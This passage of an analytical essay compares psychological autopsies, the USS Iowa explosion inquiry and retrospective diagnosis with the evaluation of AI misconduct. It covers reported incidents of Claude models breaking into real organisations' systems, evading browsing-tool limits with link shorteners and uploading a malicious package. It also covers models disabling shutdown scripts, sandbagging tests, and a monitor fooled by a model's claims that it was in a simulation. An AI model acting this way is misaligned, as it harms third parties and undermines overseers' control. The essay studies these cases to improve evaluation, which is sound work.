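Errors that affect both groups equally therefore cannot have produced most of the 90 percent. If the true rate was 40 percent, researchers with the same sensitivity would report 90 percent only if they diagnosed 87 percent of the healthy people who killed themselves, but no more than 27 percent of the healthy controls. Critics who think the figure is mostly an artefact need to identify a source of error that affects diagnoses of people who killed themselves much more than diagnoses of controls.

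These are medians, and the individual studies in the table by Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues vary widely. One in Taiwan found a disorder in 98 percent of suicides and 58 percent of controls, while an English study of nurses found one in 90 percent of suicides and 7 percent of controls. Without controls, the two results would have looked similar, even though the Taiwanese team was either studying a much less healthy population or using a much lower threshold for diagnosis. Most of the studies in the 2003 review had no controls.

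### Knowing how it ended

Knowing about the suicide is the most obvious source of error that could affect suicides more than controls. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57 percent, even though Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the account alone. Readers who heard that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, gave that outcome a higher probability instead. Being told an outcome also changed which facts readers considered important. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they were largely unable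 to.

A psychiatrist who knows that a man shot himself may give more weight to the weeks when he slept badly. Researchers could test for this by hiding the manner of death from the interviewers, but that is hard to do, because informants such as a widow will mention it. In *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary*, experienced clinicians asked about the suicide itself in interviews about people who had killed themselves and left that part out for the controls, so they knew which group each subject belonged to. It is easier to hide the manner of death from a panel. In *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis*, a panel diagnosed every subject, including the controls, from a vignette the researchers had written. Removing the manner of death from such a vignette would protect against the panel's hindsight, but not against the informant's or the interviewer's.

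Comparing suicides with people who died in accidents or suddenly is a partial test, because the informants for both groups are bereaved. Eight of the 37 studies reviewed by Favril and colleagues did this, and they found a weaker link between suicide and mental disorder than the studies with living controls did, as expected if bereavement leads relatives to report more illness. Favril and colleagues offer two other explanations: people who die in accidents share some risk factors with people who kill themselves, and some deaths recorded as accidents are probably suicides. Either would also weaken the link, so the result doesn't show how much of the link comes from grief or hindsight.

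A better test uses diagnoses that doctors made before the death, when nobody knew how the patient would die. Record linkage studies collect these by matching death registers to health records. Favril and colleagues report that autopsy studies, especially those with living controls, give largely similar estimates to record linkage studies of how much each type of disorder raises the risk. This is good evidence that hindsight did not create the link. It is weaker evidence for the 90 percent figure, because health records cover only people who sought treatment. Favril and colleagues also note that studies which follow a population over many years find a weaker link with depression, perhaps because they measure it long before the death. They also found signs of publication bias for mental disorder, so small studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published.

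Hindsight could distort a low reported rate more than a high one, because a lower rate leaves more room for false positives. Suppose that knowledge of the suicide led researchers to diagnose half of the healthy people in the suicide group, and that sensitivity was still 0.95. A reported rate of 90 percent would then correspond to a true rate of 89 percent. But the 71.1 percent that Favril and colleagues found, which is the more recent and better controlled figure, would correspond to a true rate of only 47 percent.

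An AI incident investigation, like a psychological autopsy, begins because something went wrong. Steps that would seem clumsy in an ordinary run can look sinister in one that ended with a deleted database. To reduce this bias, an evaluator can cut the transcript just before the harmful step, mix it with transcripts of runs that ended well, and ask readers who don't know which is which whether they see anything wrong.

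### Suggestion and elastic criteria

In a study published in 1968, the psychologist Maurice Temerlin had an actor play a mentally healthy man in a recorded interview. Before clinicians heard the recording, a respected colleague remarked that the man seemed neurotic but was actually quite psychotic. Fifteen of 25 psychiatrists then diagnosed a psychosis, as did 7 of 25 clinical psychologists and 5 of 45 graduate students. Nobody in the control groups did. When the colleague instead called the man healthy, everyone agreed.

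Temerlin's experiment was small and used a single actor. It also predates the symptom checklists that American psychiatry adopted in 1980, which leave less to the clinician's impression. But a checklist can't remove the effect of suggestion from a psychological autopsy, because the coroner has already ruled the death a suicide and everyone involved has probably heard that nearly all people who die by suicide are mentally ill. An evaluator who tells an AI judge that a model may be harmful to humans does something similar to Temerlin's colleague. Gupta and colleagues did this when they followed the usual wording.

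Diagnoses can also increase because the criteria change. Allen Frances, who led the work on DSM-IV, later argued that slightly looser criteria can turn large numbers of healthy people into patients, and partly blamed that edition for a surge in diagnoses of autism and attention deficit disorder. He was even more critical of its successor, DSM-5, which dropped DSM-IV's rule against diagnosing depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the symptoms were unusually severe. Frances objected that ordinary grief would now count as illness. Defenders of the change replied that bereaved people can be depressed too, and that the old rule had kept some of them from getting treatment.

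In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the wider tendency of terms such as trauma, bullying and mental disorder to expand to milder cases and new kinds of case. But in 2020 Fabiano and Haslam pooled studies that had applied successive editions of the DSM to the same people, and found no general rise in diagnoses. The criteria had loosened for some disorders and tightened for others.

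Wider criteria don't explain the 90 percent figure well. Robins and Murphy had already reached it in St. Louis in the 1950s. Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues also checked 14 studies they had excluded for using non-standard or unspecified criteria. If loose criteria had inflated the results, these studies should have found more illness than the included ones. Their average was 78.7 percent, which was lower, but not significantly.

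Loose criteria are a bigger problem in AI evaluation, which has no diagnostic manual. Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers often define the same word, such as "deception", differently, and that two well-known deception tests rely on role-play, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is deceiving or following instructions. They cite a review of AI benchmarks in which four of the nine safety benchmarks did not define what they measured and eight had no human baseline. If a deception test counts lies told by a character in a story, the measured rate of deception will rise without any change in the models.

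### Rare events among millions of logs

About one in four controls in psychological autopsy studies had a disorder. Serious misconduct by an AI model is far rarer than that, so at the same false-positive rate, a much larger share of positive findings would be wrong.

Suppose one run in 10,000 involves misconduct, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, which would be excellent for a psychiatric interview. In a million runs, the judge catches 90 of the 100 bad ones, but it also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Fewer than 1 percent of its 10,089 flags are correct. An evaluator who reported the share of flagged runs as the rate of misconduct would give a figure of about 1 percent, a hundred times the true rate.

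| Specificity | False alarms per million runs | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 47% |

A judge good enough for the bottom row flags fewer than one harmless run in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident that a judge meets this standard, an evaluator would have to test it on about 30,000 runs known to be harmless and see no false alarms.

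Adding a second judge may not remove enough false alarms, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose both judges were as accurate as the original, and the evaluator kept only the runs that both flagged. If their errors were independent, 81 bad runs and about 100 harmless ones would remain, so 45 percent of the flags would be correct. If their errors had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, about 5,600 harmless runs would remain, and only 1.5 percent of the flags would be correct. Someone would still have to read the transcripts or check them against a different kind of evidence, such as network records.

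Anthropic carried out a search of this kind in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had instructions to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

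The review, for which Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed some runs. In August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, as it reported in September. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9 percent), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

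The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts searched and one for every 1.3 million that Claude reviewed. The initial scan looked for internet access, which is usually harmless, so it wasn't wrong to flag the others. But Claude's review had to be very accurate. If Claude had wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, there would still have been about 920 false alarms.

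Finding the four known incidents again is only mildly reassuring. A search that catches half of all incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The earlier review shows that a search can also miss an incident because the judge was never given the transcript.

The total also depends on what counts as misconduct, so it means little unless that threshold is stated. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes conduct that Anthropic considers significantly less severe. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Counting these as misconduct gives a total well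 above four, and counting every workaround gives a much larger one.

Anthropic also searched for misuse by people, and the scan marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. If Anthropic had published only the number of flags, readers might have thought there had been more than a thousand attempts to build a weapon.

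### Signing apes and scheming models

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe almost as their child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which many people took as proof that she could combine words to name something new. Other researchers reported similar feats by other apes, and by the late 1970s many expected that people would soon talk with apes.

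Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared this hope and raised a chimpanzee called Nim. He recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and analysed them statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange, in no particular order. He may have learned only that if he kept signing, someone would eventually give him what he wanted. When Washoe signed "water bird", she could have been pointing out some water and then a bird. To know whether it was a name, we would need to know how often she put two signs together and how many of those pairs made no sense.

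In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025) compare this episode with research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the developers don't want. They argue that the ape researchers went wrong because they were excited by the hypothesis, were attached to their animals, relied on anecdotes, and never worked out what a duller explanation would predict. They see some of the same habits in scheming research. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal, told them that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to pursue the original goal. The researchers called this scheming, but it is hard to know how much of the result was due to the very forceful instruction.

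The criticism doesn't apply equally to all of this research. In a test of sandbagging that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its mathematics questions right. It did worse than the same model without that information, which served as a proper control. Since the 2026 incidents, concern about misbehaving models no longer depends on artificial tests. But the incidents don't settle the argument about scheming, because Anthropic found that the models were pursuing their assigned task and had not tried to hide what they did.

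Gupta and colleagues provide a control that research on emergent misalignment had often lacked. Any unusual training might weaken a model's safeguards, but when a model gives harmful answers after training on insecure code, researchers tend to conclude that something about the code made it misaligned. Following informal experiments by Woodruff and Bostock, Gupta and colleagues tested whether other unusual training also leads to misalignment. Their Llama model with unpopular tastes had a misalignment rate of 5.9 percent. When they trained the model on crude text about excrement instead, the rate was 4.5 percent.

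These numbers may mean that the harmless training damaged the model's safeguards, or that the judge mistook strange answers for malicious ones. In either case, a researcher who finds a rate of 6 percent after training on insecure code can't attribute much of it to the code's insecurity. The comparison has to use the same model, questions and judge, and it doesn't account for results far above 5 percent. It serves the same purpose as the 27 percent among controls in suicide research, which shows how much of the 90 percent would be there anyway.

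Gupta and colleagues also tested two probes designed to detect deception from a model's internal activity, using only examples in which the model was not deceiving anyone: obvious sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, a medieval peasant who holds medieval beliefs, and a translation of someone else's lie. The probes often classified these as deception. They had been trained on examples of honest and deceptive text, and may have learned to detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself. Claims that models resist being shut down suffer from the same lack of controls.

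Some evaluations have no control group because they are case series. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes thinking up situations in which an AI agent might plausibly do harm, simulating them with a tool called Petri, and reading the transcripts. It publishes those with compelling evidence of bad behaviour as case studies. This is a sensible way to discover what can go wrong, but a failure rate calculated from such a search would depend on how hard the researchers had looked, and would not show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

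### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A judge that is useless for estimating how often models misbehave can still be very good for finding the cases where they did, so its false positives may be worth accepting. If a model has broken into a company's systems, the harm is no smaller because 111 other flags were mistaken. In the example of a million runs, an evaluator has to read about 112 flagged transcripts to find each bad one. At ten minutes per transcript, that takes just under 19 hours, which is a small burden compared with the damage from almost any real break-in.

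Gupta and colleagues discuss a broader version of this point. Companies that sold tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone-depleting chemicals benefited for years from demands for more evidence, and catastrophic risks from AI may also be hard to measure until it is too late. They accept that weak evidence can justify action, such as monitoring a model more closely or having outsiders test it. They object to presenting weak evidence as though it were strong, because repeated false alarms damage the field's credibility and divert effort from real problems. This seems right, but it is harder to follow in practice than in a research paper. A regulator who wants to restrict a model has to give a reason, and admitting that the concern may be unfounded makes that reason less persuasive.

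Being too wary of false positives leads to false negatives. Terrace was right to look for a more mundane explanation of Nim's signs, but one can nearly always find a mundane explanation for a model's bad conduct too, such as that it misunderstood its instructions, was playing a part, or thought that nothing was real. Temerlin's clinicians followed a suggestion of health as readily as one of illness, and a model's own reasoning can act as such a suggestion.

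Anthropic found an example when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One group of monitors reads a model's reasoning after the fact and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. This group would have caught every incident Anthropic analysed except the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that there was no real harm. Anthropic's first account of the incidents had also relied on such statements.

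This is worse than an ordinary loss of sensitivity. The calculation for a million runs assumed that the judge misses one in ten bad runs at random. If a monitor tends to miss runs in which the model's reasoning justifies the misconduct, it will fail most often on a particular kind of misconduct, and reading more transcripts with the same monitor won't help. An evaluator could have one judge read the whole transcript, another read only the actions and their results, and a person review every case where they disagree. The second judge would have seen Mythos 5 send a package to a public registry, but not its claims about a simulation. That judge would do badly, however, on cases like those in AISI's sabotage study, where the reasoning revealed what the model's message to the user had concealed.

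## Explaining a single act by a disposition

Control groups and error rates help a researcher who has hundreds of cases. But a coroner investigating one death, or an engineer investigating one deleted database, has only a single act to explain, and may be tempted to explain it by the kind of person or model that did it. The US Navy did this in 1989, in probably the best-known failure of a psychological autopsy.

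### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, the crew of the battleship USS Iowa was loading a 16-inch gun during an exercise in the Caribbean when five bags of propellant ignited in the open breech. The explosion and fire killed 47 sailors, including everyone at the gun, so the Navy had to investigate the cause using the wreckage and what it could learn about the dead.

One officer led the inquiry, which at first looked for a technical cause. In early May the sister of Clayton Hartwig, a 24-year-old gunner's mate who had died in the turret, wrote to the ship's officers about his life insurance. The policy was more than two years old and named a shipmate, Kendall Truitt, as beneficiary. The Naval Investigative Service, the Navy's detectives, then began to look for a crime. They asked the FBI for an equivocal death analysis based on the case file alone. The file included another sailor's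 statement, made after hours of interrogation, that Hartwig had threatened to blow up the turret. The sailor withdrew the statement within days, but the detectives did not tell the FBI. In June two FBI agents concluded that Hartwig had killed himself and had staged the explosion to look like an accident.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iowa Sailor Seen as Lonely, Troubled* reports that the inquiry found Hartwig had attempted suicide in high school, kept a scrapbook about ship disasters, owned a handbook on taking revenge, and had a room full of military knives and books about war. His shipmate Truitt disagreed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hartwig Shipmate Defends Him as No 'Suicidal Freak'*, Truitt recalled that Hartwig had once talked of suicide, but Truitt had not taken the remark seriously. Truitt thought the hydraulic rammer, which pushes the powder into the gun, had malfunctioned.

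GAO's *Battleships* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the Navy combined the profile with the physical evidence. The detectives concluded from the FBI's analysis that Hartwig was the "type of person" who could commit such an act and build the device for it. Engineers had found foreign material on the projectile stuck in the barrel and taken it for traces of an electronic timer. In September 1989 the Navy announced that Hartwig had most probably caused the explosion. By the end of October its engineers had ruled out an electronic timer and instead proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool.

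The Navy had changed its account of which device was used without changing its suspect. It could do so because nothing in the profile implied one device rather than another. But a theory compatible with any device gains very little support when engineers think they have found one.

### What the experts agreed on

The House Armed Services Committee reviewed the case with help from 12 psychologists brought together by the American Psychological Association, and two psychiatrists also reviewed the material. *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident* (Poythress, Otto and colleagues, 1993) describes the psychologists' part in the review. *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel* (Otto, Poythress and colleagues, 1993) later analysed all 14 reports and found that 11 were critical of the Navy's and FBI's conclusions. An Associated Press story in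 the Roanoke Times, *Panels Blast Navy's Findings on USS Iowa Explosion* (1990), gives a slightly different count, with 10 of the 14 judging the FBI's analysis invalid.

The experts agreed much less about Hartwig himself. Otto and colleagues found that the experts' judgments varied considerably and matched only on broad categories, and Canter describes even that agreement as moderate. Canter adds that the panel had far more information than such assessments usually have, and that every member still wanted more. So although the 11 critics agreed that the FBI was too sure of its portrait of Hartwig, they had no better one to offer.

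The FBI agents replied that their analysis was an investigative technique, not a clinical one. They said that it drew on years of experience with violent deaths and that police work needs unequivocal opinions. They reported reaching a conclusive opinion in 42 of 45 such analyses. This worries Canter, with good reason. Investigators ask for an equivocal death analysis because a death is unclear, so a method that gives a firm answer 93 percent of the time needs evidence that the answers are right. One of the agents, however, thought trying to validate the method was futile.

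Canter describes work by Jobes and colleagues, who drew up 16 criteria for suicide and tested them on 35 deaths known to be accidents and 28 known to be suicides. A death qualified as suicide only if it scored above 3 for both self-infliction and intention. Researchers could give FBI analysts the files of deaths like these, remove any statement of whether the death was an accident or a suicide, and count the analysts' mistakes.

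The House panel concluded in March 1990 that, by the standards it thought the Navy should have used, the case against Hartwig was "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast*, 1990). The panel also criticised the police work. By the time the detectives arrived, nearly three weeks after the explosion, other people had contaminated the scene and nobody had recorded who had handled the evidence.

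### Steel wool and cracked pellets

Sandia National Laboratories re-examined the physical evidence at GAO's request. Its scientists calculated that the rammer had pushed the powder about 24 inches too far and squeezed it against the projectile. A crew normally rams powder at 1 to 2 feet per second, but the same lever can drive the rammer at 14 feet per second, the speed used for projectiles.

Each powder bag has a layer of loose pellets on top to bring it to the right weight. Sandia found in small-scale tests that when this layer contains only a few pellets, a fast ram can crack them, and the burning fragments can ignite the black powder in the next bag. The Navy then tested full-size bags by stacking five of them under a heavy weight and dropping the stack onto a steel plate. On the 18th drop, in May 1990, the bags exploded. The Navy stopped firing its 16-inch guns and reopened the investigation.

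In their final report, which appears in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), Sandia's scientists describe finding steel wool on the projectiles from the two neighbouring guns, neither of which had exploded. They also found it in grooves on the centre gun's projectile that a seal had protected from the blast. The chemicals the Navy had attributed to brake fluid are ingredients of a cleaning fluid that crews used on the guns and that the Navy had poured into the barrel to free the projectile. All of this material would have been there whether or not anyone had planted a bomb.

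Sandia did not prove that the explosion was an accident. It estimated a probability of 0.166 that five randomly chosen bags would include a sensitive one, and a probability of 0.087 that a fast ram would set off such a group. The probability that a fast ram would cause an explosion was therefore:

0.166 × 0.087 ≈ 0.014, or about 1 in 70

Given the uncertainties, the probability could have been as high as 1 in 16. Sandia also could not establish how fast the rammer had been moving. It called a fast ram a possible cause and thought the full truth might never be known. Canter's statement that the technical evidence showed the explosion was an accident is too strong.

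The figure of 1 in 70 means little until it is compared with the probability of sabotage. Fast rams may be rare and may seldom ignite the powder, but sailors who blow up their own turret are very rare too. GAO lists six earlier fatal powder explosions in the turrets of American battleships since 1900, all with accidental causes. It also notes that the man operating the rammer was taking part in his first live firing, and that someone had reported a problem with the gun just before the explosion.

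In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the head of the Navy, announced that the second investigation had found no evidence that anyone caused the explosion on purpose. Kelso did not accept Sandia's theory either, and said nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. The Navy offered Hartwig's family its "sincere regrets".

Hartwig did own the scrapbook and the knives, which look sinister when listed together. Suppose that one sailor in 20 owned things like these. Two or three of the 47 dead sailors would then be expected to own them by chance, and a detective who began with any of those men could have written a similar profile. To use Hartwig's belongings as evidence, the Navy needed to know what the other 46 sailors owned.

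### Assigned essays

Psychologists have studied this tendency to explain behaviour by character. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When the students believed the writers had chosen their side, they gave average estimates of about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the hostile one. When they believed an instructor had assigned the side, the averages were 44 and 23. The gap was smaller but still large, even though an assigned essay is very weak evidence of what its writer thinks. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

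An evaluator reading the log of a model that was ordered to pursue a goal at any cost is in much the same position as those students. The evaluator can see the orders in the log, and may even mention them, but may still treat the model's conduct as a sign of its disposition.

### Diagnosis at a distance

In Hartwig's case the record was thin and partly false. Vincent van Gogh left one of the fullest records of any psychiatric patient of his century, with more than 800 surviving letters, and doctors still disagree about his diagnosis. He cut off his ear in December 1888, had repeated attacks of confusion and hallucination, and shot himself in July 1890. The doctors who treated him in the south of France diagnosed epilepsy. The psychiatrist Dietrich Blumer wrote in 2002 that well over 150 physicians had since proposed diagnoses. Their diagnoses include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, syphilis,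 lead poisoning, Ménière's disease (a disorder of the inner ear) and porphyria (an inherited disorder in how the body makes blood pigment).

More letters from van Gogh would probably not settle the argument. Porphyria and bipolar disorder can both cause attacks with good months between them. A urine test during an attack could have helped to tell them apart, but nobody can do one now. In 2020, Willem Nolen and colleagues tried to narrow the list of diagnoses by conducting structured diagnostic interviews with three art historians who knew the letters well. Nolen's team considered several of the old diagnoses highly unlikely. They instead proposed a combination of a mood disorder, probably bipolar, traits of borderline personality disorder, and heavy drinking, with two episodes of delirium when he stopped drinking. They could not exclude epilepsy, his own doctors' original diagnosis. The art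 historians were unusual informants because all three had learned about him from largely the same documents.

In 2014, the neurologist Osamu Muramoto argued that a retrospective diagnosis can be meaningful, despite two objections from critics in history and the social sciences. The first is that disease categories belong to a particular time, so it may make no sense to apply a modern one to someone who lived long before it existed. The second is that nobody can verify the diagnosis. Muramoto answers that both objections confuse classifying diseases with diagnosing a patient. In his view, a diagnosis is a hypothesis that explains some symptoms. Doctors also diagnose living patients on incomplete evidence, with more or less confidence, so it is a mistake to demand that a historical diagnosis be simply true or false.

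Muramoto recommends naming a syndrome (a pattern of symptoms) and not specifying the underlying disease without a special reason. His example is Socrates, who reported hearing a warning voice since childhood and sometimes stood still for hours. For Van Gogh, "recurrent psychotic attacks with recovery in between" would be a syndrome and "porphyria" a disease.

The defence answers the first objection well but the second only partly. A doctor can start with a guess about a living patient because later tests may correct it. With a historical figure, further tests are usually impossible, so the conclusion stays close to the doctor's first guess, which may be epilepsy for a neurologist and bipolar disorder for a psychiatrist. The advice about syndromes is still sound, and it also applies to logs. A report can describe a pattern that any reader can check, such as "ran a forbidden command after writing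 that the environment was simulated", instead of naming a supposed cause, such as "deceptive".

Psychiatrists have also diagnosed living people at a distance. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked all 12,356 psychiatrists in the United States whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the 2,417 who answered, 1,189 said no, 657 said yes, and 571 said they did not know enough to judge. The magazine put the number who said no on its cover. They were fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists asked, and those who replied were not a random sample. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater rule, which bars psychiatrists from offering a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined that person and obtained permission to speak.

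Jerome Kroll and Claire Pouncey argued in 2016 that the rule was an overreaction to an embarrassing episode, and that psychiatrists routinely give courts and insurers opinions on people they have not met. Bandy Lee and other psychiatrists opposed the rule during Donald Trump's first term, claiming a duty to warn the public when they thought a leader was dangerous. Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued in 2018 that the rule wrongly treats the interview as indispensable, since research has found that interviews often add little to records and to reports from people who know the subject, and a politician can put on a good front for an hour.

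Lilienfeld and colleagues seem right about the evidence, at least for traits that show in public conduct. Consent and the harm that a careless diagnosis can do are better reasons for the Goldwater rule. The poll's main weakness as a diagnosis was that psychiatrists could give a verdict without saying what would distinguish an unfit candidate from a fit one with alarming opinions. A psychiatrist who disliked Goldwater's views on nuclear weapons could treat a speech as a symptom, while a supporter treated the same speech as frankness.

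### Two explanations and one log

Bayes' rule gives an exact account of when a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For two hypotheses A and B:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It depends only on how well the evidence fits A compared with B, so evidence that fits A perfectly doesn't help us choose between them if it fits B equally well.

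Suppose an evaluator considers two hypotheses about a model equally likely. Hypothesis A is that the model does harm whenever that helps with its task, and hypothesis B is that it does harm only when it thinks nothing is real. The evaluator then reads a log in which the model wrote that its environment was simulated and broke into a server to finish its work. A explains the break-in by its usefulness for the task, and B explains it by the model's belief that the server was fake. If both hypotheses give this log a probability of 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still even. The remark about a simulation doesn't help the evaluator choose between them without knowing how often each kind of model would write it, because a model that fits A could write it as a justification.

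Rereading the log or adding a second judge will not change this. The evaluator needs a situation in which A and B predict different things, such as one where the model has strong evidence that the server is real and breaking in would still help. Suppose that if A is true, the model does harm in 45 percent of such runs, since even a ruthless model may not find the opportunity. If B is true, it does harm in 5 percent, since it will sometimes misjudge what is real. If the model does harm in one run, the likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.05 = 9. The odds of A over B go from 1:1 to 9:1, so the probability of A rises from 50 to 90 percent.

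If the model does no harm, the ratio is 0.55 / 0.95, or about 0.58, and A falls only to 37 percent. The evaluator would need four independent harmless runs in a row to bring A down to about 10 percent. In this test, one harmful run is much stronger evidence than one harmless run, because most runs are harmless under both hypotheses.

The 90 percent figure also assumes that A and B are the only possible explanations. Suppose a third hypothesis, C, is that the model misread its instructions and thought it had permission, and that C also predicts harm 45 percent of the time. If all three start out equally likely and the model does harm, A and C each end up at 47 percent and B at 5 percent. The result makes B unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish a ruthless model (A) from a confused one (C).

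The Navy made the same mistake. According to the Roanoke Times, it defended its verdict by citing more than 20,000 technical tests that had ruled out mechanical failure, friction, unstable propellant and human error. It blamed Hartwig after eliminating the accidents it had thought of, which did not include cracked pellets.

### Shutdown resistance

The same problem arises in a dispute about whether AI models resist being turned off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, first reported their experiments in 2025. A model solved a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learned that fetching the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. Some models disabled the script by editing or replacing it, then went on to the next problem. Several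 did this even when they had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, examined the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The instructions were to finish the mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which came first. Gemini's reasoning suggested that it treated the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance, which many people had taken as evidence of self-preservation, disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In another test, they only asked the models to shut themselves down, which removed the conflict, and the models always complied.

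Gupta and colleagues cite the dispute as a case where researchers did not test simpler explanations. They list four processes that can produce the same outward behaviour: following ambiguous instructions, playing a role, finishing tasks out of a habit rewarded in training, and pursuing a real internal goal. Each should lead to different behaviour when the set-up changes.

| Explanation | Instructions give shutdown clear priority | No task left to finish | Model learns it will never run again |
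|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | Complies | Complies | Little change |
| Habit of finishing tasks | May still resist | Complies | Little change |
| Playing a role | Depends on how dramatic the wording is | Depends on the wording | Resists more |
| Goal of staying on | Resists | Resists | Resists more |

The results from Rajamanoharan and Nanda fit the first row best and count heavily against the last, at least for the models they tested. But they examined the first version of the experiment. Schlatter and colleagues later ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including variants with stronger and clearer instructions. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but some models still interfered with the script. The rate of interference reached 97 percent in one condition with an explicit instruction not to interfere. Ambiguity therefore cannot fully explain the behavior of every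 model.

The larger study also found more resistance when the prompt raised the idea of survival, for instance by telling the model that it would never run again. This fits role-play as well as it fits a goal of staying on. Models also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. Self-preservation doesn't obviously explain why the instruction's location would matter, so this result looks more like a fault in how models weigh one instruction against another.

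The habit of finishing tasks is the best single explanation of these results, and Schlatter and colleagues themselves now stress the unfinished task. This explanation is not reassuring, because a model that doesn't value its own existence may still disable a shutdown script to finish ten mathematics problems, and the person who wanted it to stop is no better off. Stuart Russell has long pointed out that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

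### Playing a part

Role-play is the hardest rival explanation to test because it can produce the same behaviour as any of the others. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about machines that resist being shut down. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, so when it pleads not to be shut down, it is producing what such a character would say. On this view, a test that places a model in an obviously dramatic situation may show only that the model responded as that kind of story would lead it to.

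An evaluator can check whether the model was role-playing by keeping the facts of the scenario but making it less dramatic. The notice could announce a routine restart in plain technical language, or the process to be stopped could be an ordinary backup job that the model needs for its task. Role-play becomes more likely if the resistance depends on words such as "shutdown" and "never run again", but those words were not the cause if the model disables the backup job's timer just as readily.

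A model that is playing a character can still do real harm if it has access to real tools, for example by deleting files. Shanahan and colleagues note that a system that merely plays at self-preservation could do as much damage as one that had the instinct. A readiness to play a dangerous character at a slight hint is also a disposition, and developers need to know about it. The remedy does depend on whether the model was role-playing. Developers might reduce role-play by changing the cues in a prompt, but this would do little about a goal that the model pursues under any wording.

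### How much the situation explains

Lemieux and Abouzeid go further and attribute the misconduct in the 2026 incidents largely to failures in the surrounding controls rather than to "an inherent property of the agent". They draw on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people with a strong goal and no legitimate way to reach it tend to invent other ways. In each group of incidents, an agent had a goal, the approved route was blocked and an illegitimate one was available.

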